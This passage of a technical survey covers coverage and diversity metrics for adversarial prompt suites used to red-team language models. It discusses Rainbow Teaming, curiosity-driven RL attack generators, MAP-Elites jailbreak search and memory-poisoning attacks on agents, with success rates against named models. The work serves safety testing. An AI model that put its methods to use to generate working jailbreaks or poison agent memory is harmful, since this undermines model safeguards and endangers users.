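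Greedy selection always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best coverage possible with the same number of prompts. Suppose the best suite of k prompts covers N prompts and the greedy suite so far covers N − s. The best suite covers at least s prompts that the greedy suite has missed, so at least one of its k members would add s/k or more. The next greedy pick adds at least as many, which closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k picks the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k × N, which is 25% of N for two picks, 36.4% for fifty, and never more than 1/e, or about 36.8%.

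Greedy selection can still fall short of the best suite, even on easy pools. If six prompts lie at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and δ is 1, the suite {2, 5} covers all of them. Four prompts tie for the first pick, and a greedy algorithm that takes 3 first covers only five prompts with two picks.

The argument doesn't use the triangle inequality, so it also holds for cosine distance. It also gives an upper limit on the coverage of any suite of the same size. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) divide the greedy coverage by 1 − 1/e to rule out targets that no such suite can reach. If 100 greedily chosen prompts cover 40% of a pool, no suite of 100 covers more than about 63%, so a tester who wants 80% needs more prompts or a larger δ.

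### When to worry about the outlier

Whether {1, 12} is a better suite than {0, 30} depends on what the dense regions of the pool represent. If the pool is a sample of what users send, dense regions are common requests, and coverage approximates the share of traffic that resembles a tested prompt. Missing the prompt at 30 then matters little. Leaving it out is also an advantage if it is a garbled file or if the budget is tiny. In an illustration from *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens* (Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues, 2022), selection by covering radius chose only outliers when limited to 5 of 600 points.

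Most adversarial pools are not sampled from traffic, so their crowded regions reflect what people found easy to write or copy, as the near-duplicates in AdvBench suggest. If a pool holds 40 wordings of one attack, all within δ of each other, and 39 attacks that resemble nothing else, a suite of one prompt can cover 51% of the pool and leave 39 of the 40 attacks untested. An attacker could use any of those 39, so for such pools missing the outliers is a fault.

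A tester can settle this afterwards by reading the uncovered prompts, discarding the garbled files and adding the real attacks to the suite.

### Other objectives on the same pool

ProbCover, the method that Yehuda and colleagues proposed, is greedy maximum coverage with a theoretical justification. It comes from active learning, where the task is to choose which examples a person should label for training. Given a budget of b examples, it seeks the set L that maximises

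P( union over x in L of the ball of radius δ around x ),

the probability that a new example lands within δ of a chosen one. Since nobody knows the true distribution, the method uses the share of the pool instead, which is the coverage defined above.

The justification concerns a classifier that gives each example the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. Yehuda and colleagues define purity as the share of examples whose whole δ-ball carries one label, and prove that

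error rate ≤ (1 − coverage) + (1 − purity).

With coverage of 90% and purity of 95%, the error is at most 15%. A larger δ raises coverage but lowers purity. For attacks, the label would be pass or fail, so the bound would help only if nearby prompts usually have the same label.

In experiments on images, ProbCover beat selection by covering radius when the budget was 100 labels. When 5,000 images were already labelled and 5,000 more were to be chosen, selection by covering radius beat random choice, and ProbCover was the least effective. A smaller δ also worked better with a larger budget. *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning* (Bae, Noh and Sutherland, 2024) replaced the sharp cut-off at δ with a gradual one and found the results much less sensitive to the setting.

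Coverage with permitted outliers fixes the share s that must be covered and minimises the distance:

r(s) = the smallest r at which some suite of k prompts covers at least a share s of the pool.

With s = 100%, this is the ordinary k-center problem. For two picks from the eight prompts, the radius is 10 if the suite must cover all eight, 2 if it may miss one, and 1 if it may miss two. A sharp drop, such as the one from 10 to 2, means that a few isolated prompts determine the radius.

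Moon and colleagues used this objective to choose personas, short descriptions of people that they put in a prompt to vary a model's answers. Their chosen set covered 90% of the pool, compared with 59% for a random set. A set chosen to maximize the distance between its two closest members covered only 0.5% at the same radius. But personas spread farther apart tended to produce more varied answers, so low coverage was not a disadvantage for varying the answers.

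Facility location needs no threshold. It maximises

f(C) = sum over p in P of ( max over c in C of similarity(p, c) ),

which adds up how similar each pool prompt is to its closest selected prompt. With cosine similarity, this is the same as minimising the average cosine distance to the suite. On the line, minimising the average distance gives {1, 12}, as before. Facility location favours prompts in the middle of large groups, but unlike graph coverage it distinguishes a near miss from a distant one. Suppose the pool had two more prompts, at 15 and 16, and the suite {1, 12} could take a third pick. Graph coverage with δ = 2 would choose 15 or 16, because either covers two new prompts. Facility location would choose 30, which reduces the total distance more.

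Vote-k selection, introduced in *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners* (2022), works on a nearest-neighbour graph. Each unselected prompt votes for the k prompts closest to it, and its vote loses weight if it already has selected neighbours:

score of u = sum over unselected v that list u of ρ^(−number of selected prompts that v lists),

where ρ is a constant above 1. Take k = 2 and ρ = 10. The prompt at 12 wins the first round with four votes, from 10, 11, 13 and 30. Those four voters now count for 0.1 each, so the next pick comes from the group at 0, 1 and 2, whose members have two full votes apiece. If it is 0, the third pick is 11, right beside 12. The prompt at 30 never gets a vote because no other prompt lists it.

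Passing over isolated examples suits the method's original purpose, which is to choose examples for people to label so that the most relevant ones can later be included in a model's prompt. An example that resembles nothing else will seldom be relevant. In adversarial testing, however, passing over such examples is a serious weakness. The votes also favour any prompt that the embedding makes a neighbour of too many others. Later methods for the same task keep the graph but change how they select from it. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes one, IDEAL, that simulates influence spreading along the links. *FastGAS* (2024) combines greedy selection with an algorithm that divides the graph into parts.

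### Comparing a suite with a reference set

A tester can also use coverage to compare two sets of prompts made by different people. The tester takes an existing benchmark as the reference set, finds each reference prompt's nearest neighbour in the new suite, and counts the reference prompt as covered if the distance is below a threshold. The reverse calculation gives novelty, the share of the new suite that has no close neighbour in the reference set. A suite that only rewords the benchmark has high coverage and almost no novelty.

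In *Inverting the Shield*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured both for prompts they generated from government regulations and AI companies' usage policies. The table shows how much of four benchmarks of harmful requests their prompts covered at three cosine distances.

| Reference set | Within 0.4 | Within 0.5 | Within 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| HarmBench | 45% | 74% | 93% |
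| AIR-Bench | 29% | 68% | 95% |
| SOS-Bench | 9% | 54% | 95% |

At a threshold of 0.4, the new prompts cover HarmBench five times as well as SOS-Bench, which concerns hazardous scientific knowledge, but at 0.6 they cover SOS-Bench slightly better than HarmBench. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 also lowers their novelty relative to HarmBench from 96% to 35%. A loose threshold makes differences between methods harder to see. For example, leaving out one stage of the generator lowered average coverage by 5.4 percentage points at 0.4 but by only 1.7 at 0.6. Since adding prompts can only raise coverage, a suite of thousands has an advantage over a small one regardless of quality.

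Lu and colleagues weight these percentages so that a dense cluster of redundant prompts does not dominate the score. They weight each reference prompt by the distance to its 15th nearest neighbour within its own set, so isolated prompts count for more. If we use the second nearest neighbour for the eight-prompt pool, the weights are 2, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 2 and 18. With δ = 2, the suite {1, 12} then covers 38% of the total weight, while {0, 30} covers 79%. Weighting therefore makes the score sensitive to outliers again, so the data again needs cleaning.

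Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*, apply a similar correction when sampling training text. They estimate how crowded each example's surroundings are by computing

score(y) = sum over x in the dataset of k(x, y),

where k is a similarity that fades with distance, and they make an example's chance of selection inversely proportional to its score. If k simply counted the prompts within 2, the prompt at 30 would have a 32% chance of being the first one drawn, compared with 12.5% under uniform sampling.

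### Finding untested groups

The graph can help show whether the missed prompts are scattered or belong together, which a coverage percentage does not show. A connected component is a set of prompts that are linked to one another, directly or through other prompts, but not to any prompt outside the set. With δ = 2, the eight-prompt pool has three components, and the suite {0, 30} leaves one of them, the four prompts from 10 to 13, entirely untested.

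Components are less useful in large pools, where chains of links merge unrelated texts. When Pranjić and colleagues set δ 10% below the value that connected all 7,532 posts, 7,511 of them were still in one component. A tester can instead look for communities, which are groups with many more internal links than expected by chance.

*Do Anything Now* (2023) built a neighbour graph of jailbreak prompts (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) collected from the internet. The researchers linked prompts with a similarity above 0.5, which kept 0.457% of all possible links. The Louvain method, which they chose, found 131 communities, and three other algorithms found between 127 and 140, though similar counts don't prove that the algorithms grouped the prompts the same way. To find gaps, a tester could mark the suite's prompts on such a graph, list the communities that contain none of them,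 and read a few prompts from each, starting with the largest.

### Setting δ

The choice of δ can reverse the ranking of two suites. The table gives the number of prompts covered in the eight-prompt pool.

| δ | {1, 12} | {0, 30} |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 13 | 7 | 8 |

One way to calibrate δ is to use a percentile of the distances between pairs of prompts. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues, 2026) sets δ this way and shrinks four ordinary benchmarks by selecting the largest possible set of prompts with no links between them. Such a set always covers the whole pool, because any uncovered prompt could be added to it, so δ determines the size of the suite. In the eight-prompt pool with δ = 2, the largest set has four prompts, for example 0, 10, 13 and 30, although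 1, 12 and 30 would cover the pool.

They recommend setting δ at the 20th percentile of pairwise distances. A percentile adjusts to the scale of the embedding, but it can link surprisingly many prompts. The 20th links one pair in five, so a prompt in a pool of 1,000 has about 200 neighbours on average, whereas *Do Anything Now* linked fewer than one pair in 200. A percentile also depends on the pool, since adding irrelevant prompts makes the typical pair more distant, which raises δ and makes coverage easier to achieve.

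*Construction of the similarity matrix for the spectral clustering method* (2019) discusses two neighbour-based rules for choosing δ. The first takes the smallest δ that connects the whole graph, which a single outlier can inflate. In the eight-prompt pool it would be 17. The second averages the distance from each point to its Kth nearest neighbour. With K = 2, this gives 3.6 for the eight prompts, or 1.6 without the outlier.

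These rules ignore what the prompts mean. Yehuda and colleagues instead choose the largest δ that keeps purity at 95%. They have no labels at that stage, so they use automatically found clusters in their place. A tester could use harm categories or attack techniques in the same way, or could choose δ by reading pairs of prompts at various distances. Researchers did the latter when thinning a set of requests for testing model specifications. Whatever the method, it helps to fix δ before comparing suites and to report coverage at several values, as Lu and colleagues do.

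### Trials on adversarial prompts

Much of this is borrowed from work outside adversarial testing. ProbCover, vote-k and coverage with permitted outliers were tested on images, ordinary language tasks and personas. Lu and colleagues and *Do Anything Now* worked with adversarial prompts, but they used the distances to compare or describe sets rather than to select a suite.

*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) tests facility location on harmful requests. It compares ten methods for selecting 50 representative behaviours from 278 in HarmBench, with a quota for each of five harm categories. The average similarity between a behaviour and its nearest selected one was about 0.57 with random selection, 0.629 with greedy facility location and 0.631 with the exact optimum. The greedy method took less than a hundredth of a second. The paper contradicts itself on the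 worst-covered behaviour, crediting both facility location and k-center with the best result. Facility location maximises average similarity, so the comparison shows that the greedy algorithm comes close to the optimum, but not that its 50 behaviours expose more failures than a random 50.

In the closest thing to an independent check, Kjorvezir and colleagues used existing scores for 66 models on ordinary benchmarks to test whether a subset of a benchmark ranked the models in the same order as the full benchmark. At the 20th percentile, the rank correlation (1 means identical order) averaged 0.983 for their graph method, 0.982 for k-center and 0.986 for random subsets of the same size. On the three benchmarks with category labels, the graph method's subsets were more evenly spread over the categories than at least 92% of random ones, although the method did not use the labels.

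Because this even selection changed the mix of easy and hard questions, scores on the graph-selected subsets differed from those on the full benchmarks by 2.7 to 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with 1.5 to 3.0 for random subsets. A tester who selects attacks this way should likewise not treat the suite's failure rate as an estimate of the pool's. The tester could estimate the pool's failure rate from an additional random sample.

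## Coverage of categories and feature combinations

A neighbour graph can show that a suite misses a group of prompts, but somebody has to read the prompts to find out what the group is. Category-based criteria start from the names. The tester lists the kinds of harm, styles of attack or clauses of a policy that matter, treats each entry or combination of entries as a cell, and assigns every prompt to a cell. Then

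cell coverage = (number of cells containing at least one prompt) / (number of cells).

Ten kinds of harm and ten attack styles make 100 combinations, and a suite with prompts for 85 of them has 85% coverage. The tester can next write prompts for the 15 missing combinations.

This score is flawed because any single prompt fills a cell, however weak it is. A clumsy request that every model refuses counts as much as 50 strong attacks. Counting only successful prompts only partly fixes this, because one lucky success in thousands of attempts also fills the cell.

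*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter standard, counting a category as covered only if an attack generator finds more than 1,000 distinct successful prompts in 10,000 attempts. It uses the 14 categories of unsafe content defined for Llama Guard, a safety classifier. A prompt succeeds only if all five responses to it are unsafe, so a prompt that draws an unsafe response half the time would succeed only about 3% of the time. The paper's basic method covered 9 of the 14 categories when attacking Llama 3.1 8B.

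A high threshold for success leads a generator to repeat attacks that work. When Hu and colleagues trained the generator on its own successes, coverage rose to 13 categories, but the average number of distinct topics per category fell from 196 to 182. When they started from a larger set of successes and removed near-duplicates before training, the generator covered 12 categories with an average of 346 topics each.

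### When features combine

If every combination of prompt features gets its own cell, the number of cells grows quickly as features are added. Eight features, such as harm, style, language and length, with five possible values each, give 5^8 = 390,625 combinations, far too many to test.

Pairwise coverage is a weaker criterion that requires every value of each feature to appear at least once with every value of each other feature. Eight features with five values each form 28 pairs of features, with 25 value pairs for each, or 700 in total. Each test covers 28 value pairs, one for each pair of features, so covering all 700 takes at least 700 / 28 = 25 tests.

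Eight features with five values each need more than 25 tests. If 25 tests cover all 25 value pairs of any two features, each pair occurs exactly once, so no two tests agree on more than one feature. Each value of a feature also appears in exactly five tests, so for each feature, any given test shares its value with four others. These groups of four cannot overlap, so eight features would require 32 other tests. There are only 24, which is enough for six features at most.

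A simple construction covers the eight features with 49 tests, one for each pair of digits a and b from 0 to 6. In each test, the features take the values b, a, a + b, a + 2b and so on up to a + 6b, each replaced by its remainder after division by 7. Across the suite, any two features take every pair of values from 0 to 6 exactly once. Replacing each 5 and 6 with any of the five permitted values leaves every required pair covered. Software engineers call such a suite a covering array, and *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several programs that build them, including ACTS and PICT.

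If two particular values always cause a failure together, a pairwise suite will expose it. The method therefore assumes that most failures depend on only a few features, an assumption that *TestifAI* (2026) says underlies all testing of this kind. The eight features have 7,000 combinations of three values, and the 49 tests can cover at most 2,744 of them (39%), so the suite could easily miss a failure that needs three particular values. It could also miss a failure that occurs with low probability, if each test runs only once.

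*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) compared pairwise suites with simpler choices, although it used ordinary distortions, not attacks. Models received a degraded image and a question containing typing or formatting errors. Five kinds of image distortion and five kinds of text error, each at four strengths, gave 400 combinations. Wan and Wang ran all 400 on every question, so they could work out what any smaller suite would have found.

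They then took the questions that a model answered correctly whenever only the image or only the text was distorted. The two Qwen models got 26% and 29% of these questions wrong under at least one of the 400 combinations. The table shows how many of those vulnerable questions each method found with 25 tests per question.

| Choice of 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
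| Pairwise covering array | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest distortions first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that most often broke other models | 80% | 80% |

Pairwise suites beat random choice, but even the best of 64 covering arrays did worse than the crude rule of starting with the strongest distortions. According to Wan and Wang, the failures occurred at particular combinations of settings for all four features (two kinds and two strengths), and the crude rule reached those combinations sooner. The best method needed complete results from three other models, which took hundreds of thousands of model calls. A covering array makes most sense when the tester has no such results and does not know which values are dangerous.

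### Keeping the best attack in each cell

A tester who wants strong attacks in every cell can search for them with MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015. The algorithm stores the best solution found so far for each cell. It repeatedly makes an altered copy of a stored solution and determines which cell the copy belongs to. If that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring solution, the algorithm stores the copy there.

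Attacks compete only within their own cell, so a very effective attack in one cell doesn't push out weaker ones elsewhere. This counters mode collapse, at least between cells. For example, suppose one cell holds an attack that scores 0.9 and another holds one that scores 0.2. A new attack scoring 0.4 enters the archive if it belongs to the second cell but not if it belongs to the first.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) applied the method to adversarial prompts, using an archive of ten risk categories by ten attack styles. Each round starts with a random prompt from the archive and a target cell, usually one whose current prompt does poorly. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the target cell, and the model under test responds. A judge compares this response with the response to the cell's current prompt, and the cell keeps the prompt that drew the more unsafe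 response.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 prompts succeeded against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B. Every cell held a prompt, so plain cell coverage was 100%, but it did not measure how many prompts succeeded. Rewriting prompts from other cells gave a higher success rate than altering prompts only within their own cell.

The cells overlap, however, and a single prompt can often fit several categories. Samvelyan and colleagues discard a rewrite if its wording is too close to the original. When they dropped this rule, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the same effective prompts filled many cells. Shared wording across the archive, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. Counting successful cells would favor the archive built without the rule, although it contains fewer different attacks.

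They also file each rewrite under its target cell without using a classifier to confirm that it belongs there, since such classifiers make mistakes too. One of their two judges counts a success only if the response violates the intended risk category, so it checks the risk category but not the attack style.

Keeping one prompt per cell also throws away information about how easy the cell is to attack. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps every prompt that a judge model rates as more than 60% likely to have drawn an unsafe response. Against the model Ministral 8B, it kept about 10,400 prompts on average, compared with 100 in the original design. The paper measures variety only on a reduced set with one prompt per cell, so it's unclear how much the other 10,300 or so prompts differ from one another.

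### Filled cells and vulnerable cells

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares MAP-Elites with other attack methods on a common grid. A language model rates each prompt from 0 to 1 on how indirectly it makes its request and on how much authority its writer claims. Dividing both scales into 25 steps gives 625 cells. Judge models then score the response to each prompt for ten kinds of harm, and the highest of these scores becomes the prompt's score. A cell counts as vulnerable if any prompt in it scores above 0.5.

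Every method had 15,000 queries per model. PAIR uses a language model to refine a prompt over several rounds, and TAP explores several lines of refinement and drops the weak ones. GCG searches for a string of characters to append to the prompt. The cell counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, filled | Llama-3-8B, vulnerable | GPT-OSS-20B, filled | GPT-OSS-20B, vulnerable |
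|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 394 (63.0%) | 370 | 227 (36.3%) | 146 |
| PAIR | 384 (61.4%) | 291 | 395 (63.2%) | 73 |
| TAP | 261 (41.8%) | 255 | 160 (25.6%) | 68 |
| GCG | 45 (7.2%) | 173 | 217 (34.7%) | 0 |
| Random prompts | 33 (5.3%) | 30 | 5 (0.8%) | 3 |

(One of the GCG figures for Llama-3-8B must be wrong, since 45 filled cells cannot include 173 vulnerable ones.)

On Llama-3-8B, MAP-Elites and PAIR filled almost the same number of cells, but MAP-Elites found 79 more vulnerable ones. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled 395 cells, of which 73 (18%) were vulnerable, while MAP-Elites filled 227, of which 146 (64%) were. A tester who chose the method with the higher coverage on this model would have found half as many vulnerable cells. GCG filled 217 cells on the same model, none of which were vulnerable.

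The comparison somewhat favours MAP-Elites, because it uses its queries to improve the best prompt in each of these same cells, while PAIR and TAP target individual harmful requests. The small differences in coverage may also be noise. MAP-Elites and PAIR differ by only 1.6 percentage points on Llama-3-8B. In another experiment, with five other models, a budget of 3,000 queries and three runs each, coverage of Llama 4 Maverick averaged 24.3% with a standard deviation of 15.0 percentage points.

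On a third model, GPT-5-Mini, MAP-Elites filled 452 cells (72.3%) and found none vulnerable. Coverage is useful here because finding no failures in 452 cells is much better evidence of safety than finding none in five. But the highest score was exactly 0.50 for every method tried on this model, and also for GCG on GPT-OSS-20B. This repeated maximum looks like a product of the scoring, whose settings give equal weight to the judges' votes and to their probabilities. If the score is a simple average of the two, a response that no judge votes unsafe cannot exceed 0.5, however high a probability of being unsafe the judges give it.

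The share of filled cells that are vulnerable can also mislead. When Munshi and colleagues tried a defence that rewrites each prompt before Llama-3-8B receives it, this share fell only from 93.9% to 91.5%. But the number of filled cells fell from 394 to about 117, so the number of vulnerable cells fell from 370 to about 107. Coverage may have dropped because the defence worked. The settings include a minimum score of 0.05 for "empty" cells, and if weaker prompts leave their cell empty, a safer model will appear less thoroughly tested.

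### Steering and selecting by category

Cell counts can also guide a generator towards gaps in coverage. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) tests AI agents that keep instructions and memories in files between tasks. It separates two stages of an attack: getting malicious text into those files, and causing harm in a later task once the text is there. Its nine risk categories and twelve attack strategies give 108 pairs.

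Without guidance, the generator tends to return to a few familiar pairs. It therefore receives a running count of the attacks collected for each pair, instructions to favour neglected pairs, and a summary of overused scenarios and phrasings to avoid. The first 500 successful attacks covered more than 95 of the 108 pairs (88%) for the later stage and more than 65 (60%) for the earlier one. An attack counted toward coverage only if it succeeded in a trial run.

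Broad coverage of pairs can still leave most finer combinations untested. The fixed benchmark that Li and colleagues drew from their results has 330 cases, which cover 100 of the 108 pairs of risk and strategy. The full scheme also records the stage and which of five kinds of file the attack involves, making 1,080 combinations. Only 300 of the cases involve the persistent files, so they cover at most 28% of the full combinations.

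A tester who selects from existing prompts has to decide how much attack success to give up for coverage. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, ran existing attack methods on 200 harmful goals from HarmBench against four small models and selected 500 of the resulting prompts. They compared several ways of using the small models' results to select prompts, then ran each suite on ten other models.

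| Selection | Success rate | Goals in the suite | Goals with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.1% | 95% | 66.7% |
| Most successful prompts | 81.8% | 77.5% | 66.9% |
| Best prompts for each goal in turn | 73.3% | 100% | 85.4% |
| Best prompt for each goal, then most successful | 80.3% | 100% | 81.0% |

Selecting by success alone raised the success rate by nearly 29 points over random selection, but the suite exposed failures on practically the same share of goals and omitted 45 of the 200 goals. Reserving one place in the suite for each goal lowered the success rate by 1.5 points and raised the share of goals with exposed failures by 14 points. In a version with multi-turn conversations, the same rule gave a slightly higher success rate (78.1% compared with 77.5%), so covering every goal does not always reduce success.

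### Coverage of written requirements

A policy or specification can supply the cells directly, one for each requirement, but someone must then decide which tests exercise which requirement. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* automates this for software that a language model writes from a description, using the attention check explained earlier. Its exact rule is that a test covers a requirement if

surprise with the requirement emphasised − surprise without emphasis < τ,

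where τ is a threshold at or below zero. To keep the calculation simple, the researchers ask the model whether the test follows from the description and take the negative logarithm of the probability of "yes". If emphasis raises that probability from 0.60 to 0.75, surprise falls from 0.51 to 0.29. With τ = −0.1, the test covers the requirement.

One example is a function that should average the whole numbers from n to m and return −1 if n is greater than m. A faulty program omits the −1 rule. Two ordinary tests execute every line of this program, but neither covers that rule.

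A language model then wrote extra tests for faulty programs, using either the requirements that existing tests missed or the program with its unexecuted lines marked. Tests guided by requirements detected 49% of the faults in one set of programming tasks and 57% in another, compared with 18% and 24% for tests guided by code. Part of the difference probably comes from showing the model the faulty program. In the first set, the code-guided tests made 61% of the faulty programs behave differently from a correct one, but most of those tests did not count as detections, perhaps because the model took the faulty program's output to be the right answer.

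Adversarial testers could check the clauses of a usage policy in the same way, but these experiments don't show that this would work. An attack often conceals its purpose, and a model that doesn't detect the purpose may not link the attack to the clause it violates. The method also requires access to the model's attention and probabilities, so most commercial models can't be used for the measurement, though they can still be tested.

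### The category nobody listed

The main argument for cells is that people can read and check the result. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* sorts attacks by strategy and by how they encode the request. GPT-4o-mini was most vulnerable to hypothetical and multi-turn framing, and Gemini 2.0 Flash to direct requests in a simple cipher, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted every strategy fairly well. Developers can act on these findings. An auditor can also read the prompts in a cell, decide whether they belong there, and object if an important category is missing, but can't dispute a covering radius of 0.4 in the same way.

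A list of categories can reveal gaps only in the categories it names, and merging similar categories can raise the coverage score without adding any prompts. MAP-Elites doesn't help with missing categories, because it searches only for better attacks within the cells defined at the start.

A list of attack categories can go out of date when agents gain new features, such as files that persist between tasks. On AgentDojo, an older benchmark for agents that use tools, Li and colleagues found that attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time against GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On their own cases, which plant malicious text in persistent files, the rates were 64.7% and 62.0%. The comparison isn't quite fair, since they kept only cases that had already worked in a trial run. Still, a list written before agents had such files would have had no category for these attacks, so a suite could have covered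 the whole list without including any of them.

A tester can reduce the problem by adding a cell for prompts that fit nowhere else and reading its contents regularly. Distance-based novelty rewards and clusters of a model's internal activations go further because they need no list of categories. They can single out an unfamiliar group of prompts, but a person still has to work out what the prompts have in common before the group can become a category.

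## Rewarding novelty while generating attacks

A novelty reward scores each new prompt by its distance from the prompts that a generator has already written. In the simplest version, a prompt earns

reward = success + w × distance from earlier prompts,

where success is the judge's score for the response and w is a weight. Suppose a reworded copy of a known attack succeeds (score 1) at a distance of 0.1 from earlier prompts, while a strange new prompt fails (score 0) at a distance of 0.9. With w = 1 they earn 1.1 and 0.9. With w = 2 they earn 1.2 and 1.8, so the generator does best by writing novel prompts that don't work.

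### Why generators collapse without a bonus

Many attack generators are language models trained with reinforcement learning. The generator writes a prompt, the model under test responds, a judge scores the response, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring prompts more likely. If the reward depends only on success, a repeated attack earns as much as a new one. Suppose one attack succeeds 90% of the time and nine others succeed 80% of the time. A generator that always uses the first attack averages 0.90, while one that uses all ten equally often averages 0.81. Even when training works correctly, this reward therefore favors mode collapse, in which the generator keeps producing the same few attacks.

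Training can also settle on an attack just because it worked early. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common training method in which the generator writes a group of prompts for the same task. Each prompt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes prompts with a positive advantage more likely. If two prompts in a group of eight succeed, each has an advantage of 1.73 and each failed prompt has −0.58, so training reinforces whatever attack those two used. Once all eight succeed, every advantage is zero, and the success reward no longer pushes the generator towards other attacks.

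Simple ways to make the attacks more varied aren't enough. In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) tried a heavier penalty for moving away from the original language model, which made the prompts more varied but less effective. Sampling more randomly, at a temperature of 2.0 instead of 0.7, also increased variety, but by much less than a novelty reward did.

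### Distance from all earlier prompts, or only the nearest

Hong and colleagues' own method gives each prompt x the reward

R(y) − β × drift − λ₀ × log π(x) + λ₁ × word novelty(x) + λ₂ × meaning novelty(x).

R(y) is the toxicity score of the response y. Drift measures how far the generator has moved from the original language model, and penalising it keeps the prompts readable. π(x) is the probability that the generator gives to its own prompt, so the third term favours unlikely prompts. The constants β and λ are weights. The two novelty terms are

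word novelty(x) = − sum over n of overlap(x, n)

meaning novelty(x) = − sum over earlier prompts x′ of cosine similarity(x, x′),

where overlap(x, n) measures how far the n-word sequences in x repeat those in earlier prompts, and the cosine similarity is between sentence embeddings. Both terms compare x with everything the generator has written during training.

The generator had 137 million parameters. One task was to extend film reviews so that another small model would continue them with toxic text. On this task, the generator trained with novelty rewards drew about as many toxic responses as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and its prompts were more varied. Against two models that follow instructions, its prompts were again more varied and also drew more toxic responses. Hong and colleagues suggest that exploration helps there because effective prompts are harder to find.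 Rewarding unlikely prompts did little for variety by itself. Rewarding word novelty increased variety in both wording and embeddings, and combining all the reward terms worked best.

The method also found 196 prompts that drew responses classified as toxic from Llama 2 7B Chat, a model with safety training. But the four examples in the main text read as polite, if confused, refusals. In one, the model explains that becoming a doctor is not a realistic option for a language model, and the classifier gives this reply a 94% probability of being toxic. At least some of the prompts therefore exposed a weakness in the classifier rather than in the model.

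Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, changed both halves of the reward. They argue that comparing a prompt with the whole history works less and less well as the history grows. Suppose the generator has written 1,000 prompts and then finds one whose similarity to all of them is 0.1. After ten copies of it, the average similarity of an eleventh copy to the history is still only 0.11, so the generator can go on collecting nearly the full bonus. Zhao and colleagues therefore use only the k most similar earlier prompts:

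meaning novelty(x) = − (1/k) × sum over the k nearest earlier prompts x′ of cosine similarity(x, x′).

With k = 5, the average similarity reaches 1 after five copies, so the bonus falls to zero. If k were 1, the bonus would depend on the distance to the nearest earlier prompt, the same distance that farthest-point selection maximises.

Their other change turns success from a reward into a requirement. A toxicity score of 0.96 is hardly more useful to a tester than one of 0.83, they argue, and chasing the higher score uses up effort that could go into variety. It also encourages the generator to exploit the judge's mistakes. For success alone, the new objective is

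novelty rewards − λ × (required success score − actual success score),

and a similar term requires the prompts to be readable. The weight λ rises while the generator falls short of the requirement and shrinks once the generator exceeds it, so nobody has to guess a fixed value. Zhao and colleagues report more varied prompts than the curiosity method at several levels of attack success. Against Llama models with stronger safety training, the fixed weights of the curiosity method made its success rate fall drastically.

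### An archive of failures

*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) rewards novelty without training a generator. Its method, STELLAR-D, is an evolutionary search that extends the STELLAR framework. It describes each test by features that cover content, style and small errors such as typos or missing words.

The program first converts the features to numbers. A value from an ordered list becomes its position, counting from zero, divided by the length of the list. In the list 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5, a restaurant rating of 4 becomes 1/4 = 0.25. A value with no natural order, such as "hospital", becomes its position without the division. The search starts with 20 random combinations, and rules remove absurd ones, such as a car repair shop with a type of cuisine.

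A language model turns each combination into a prompt, and the program runs it. Each test then receives one or more scores for the quality of the response, where low means bad, and a novelty score:

novelty of x = min over t in the archive of d(t, x).

The archive holds earlier failures, and d is the distance between the embeddings of two prompts. A test therefore scores well if it is far from even the most similar failure found so far.

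The program creates new tests by swapping features between existing ones or changing features at random. Crossing an Italian restaurant rated 4 with a German bar rated 5 can produce an Italian bar rated 5. The program also replaces the worst-scoring tests, normally ones that have not failed, with new random combinations of features. A greedy version, STELLAR-DS, generates several candidates for each replacement and picks the one farthest from the archive, much like adaptive random testing.

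Whether a test survives depends on all its scores. One test outranks another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. For example, suppose three tests have response scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 and novelty scores of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The second and third both outrank the first, but neither outranks the other. This method avoids having to weight the scores, but a very novel test can survive even if the application handles it correctly. A failure enters the archive only if its distance from every failure already there is more than 0.2, which keeps out close rewordings.

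### Fewer failures, spread more widely

Sorokin and colleagues sent unsafe requests to chat models and also tested two in-car navigation assistants and two assistants that control functions such as windows and heating. They paired these five systems with various language models, which gave 18 configurations. Each run lasted two hours, and they ran more than one million tests in total.

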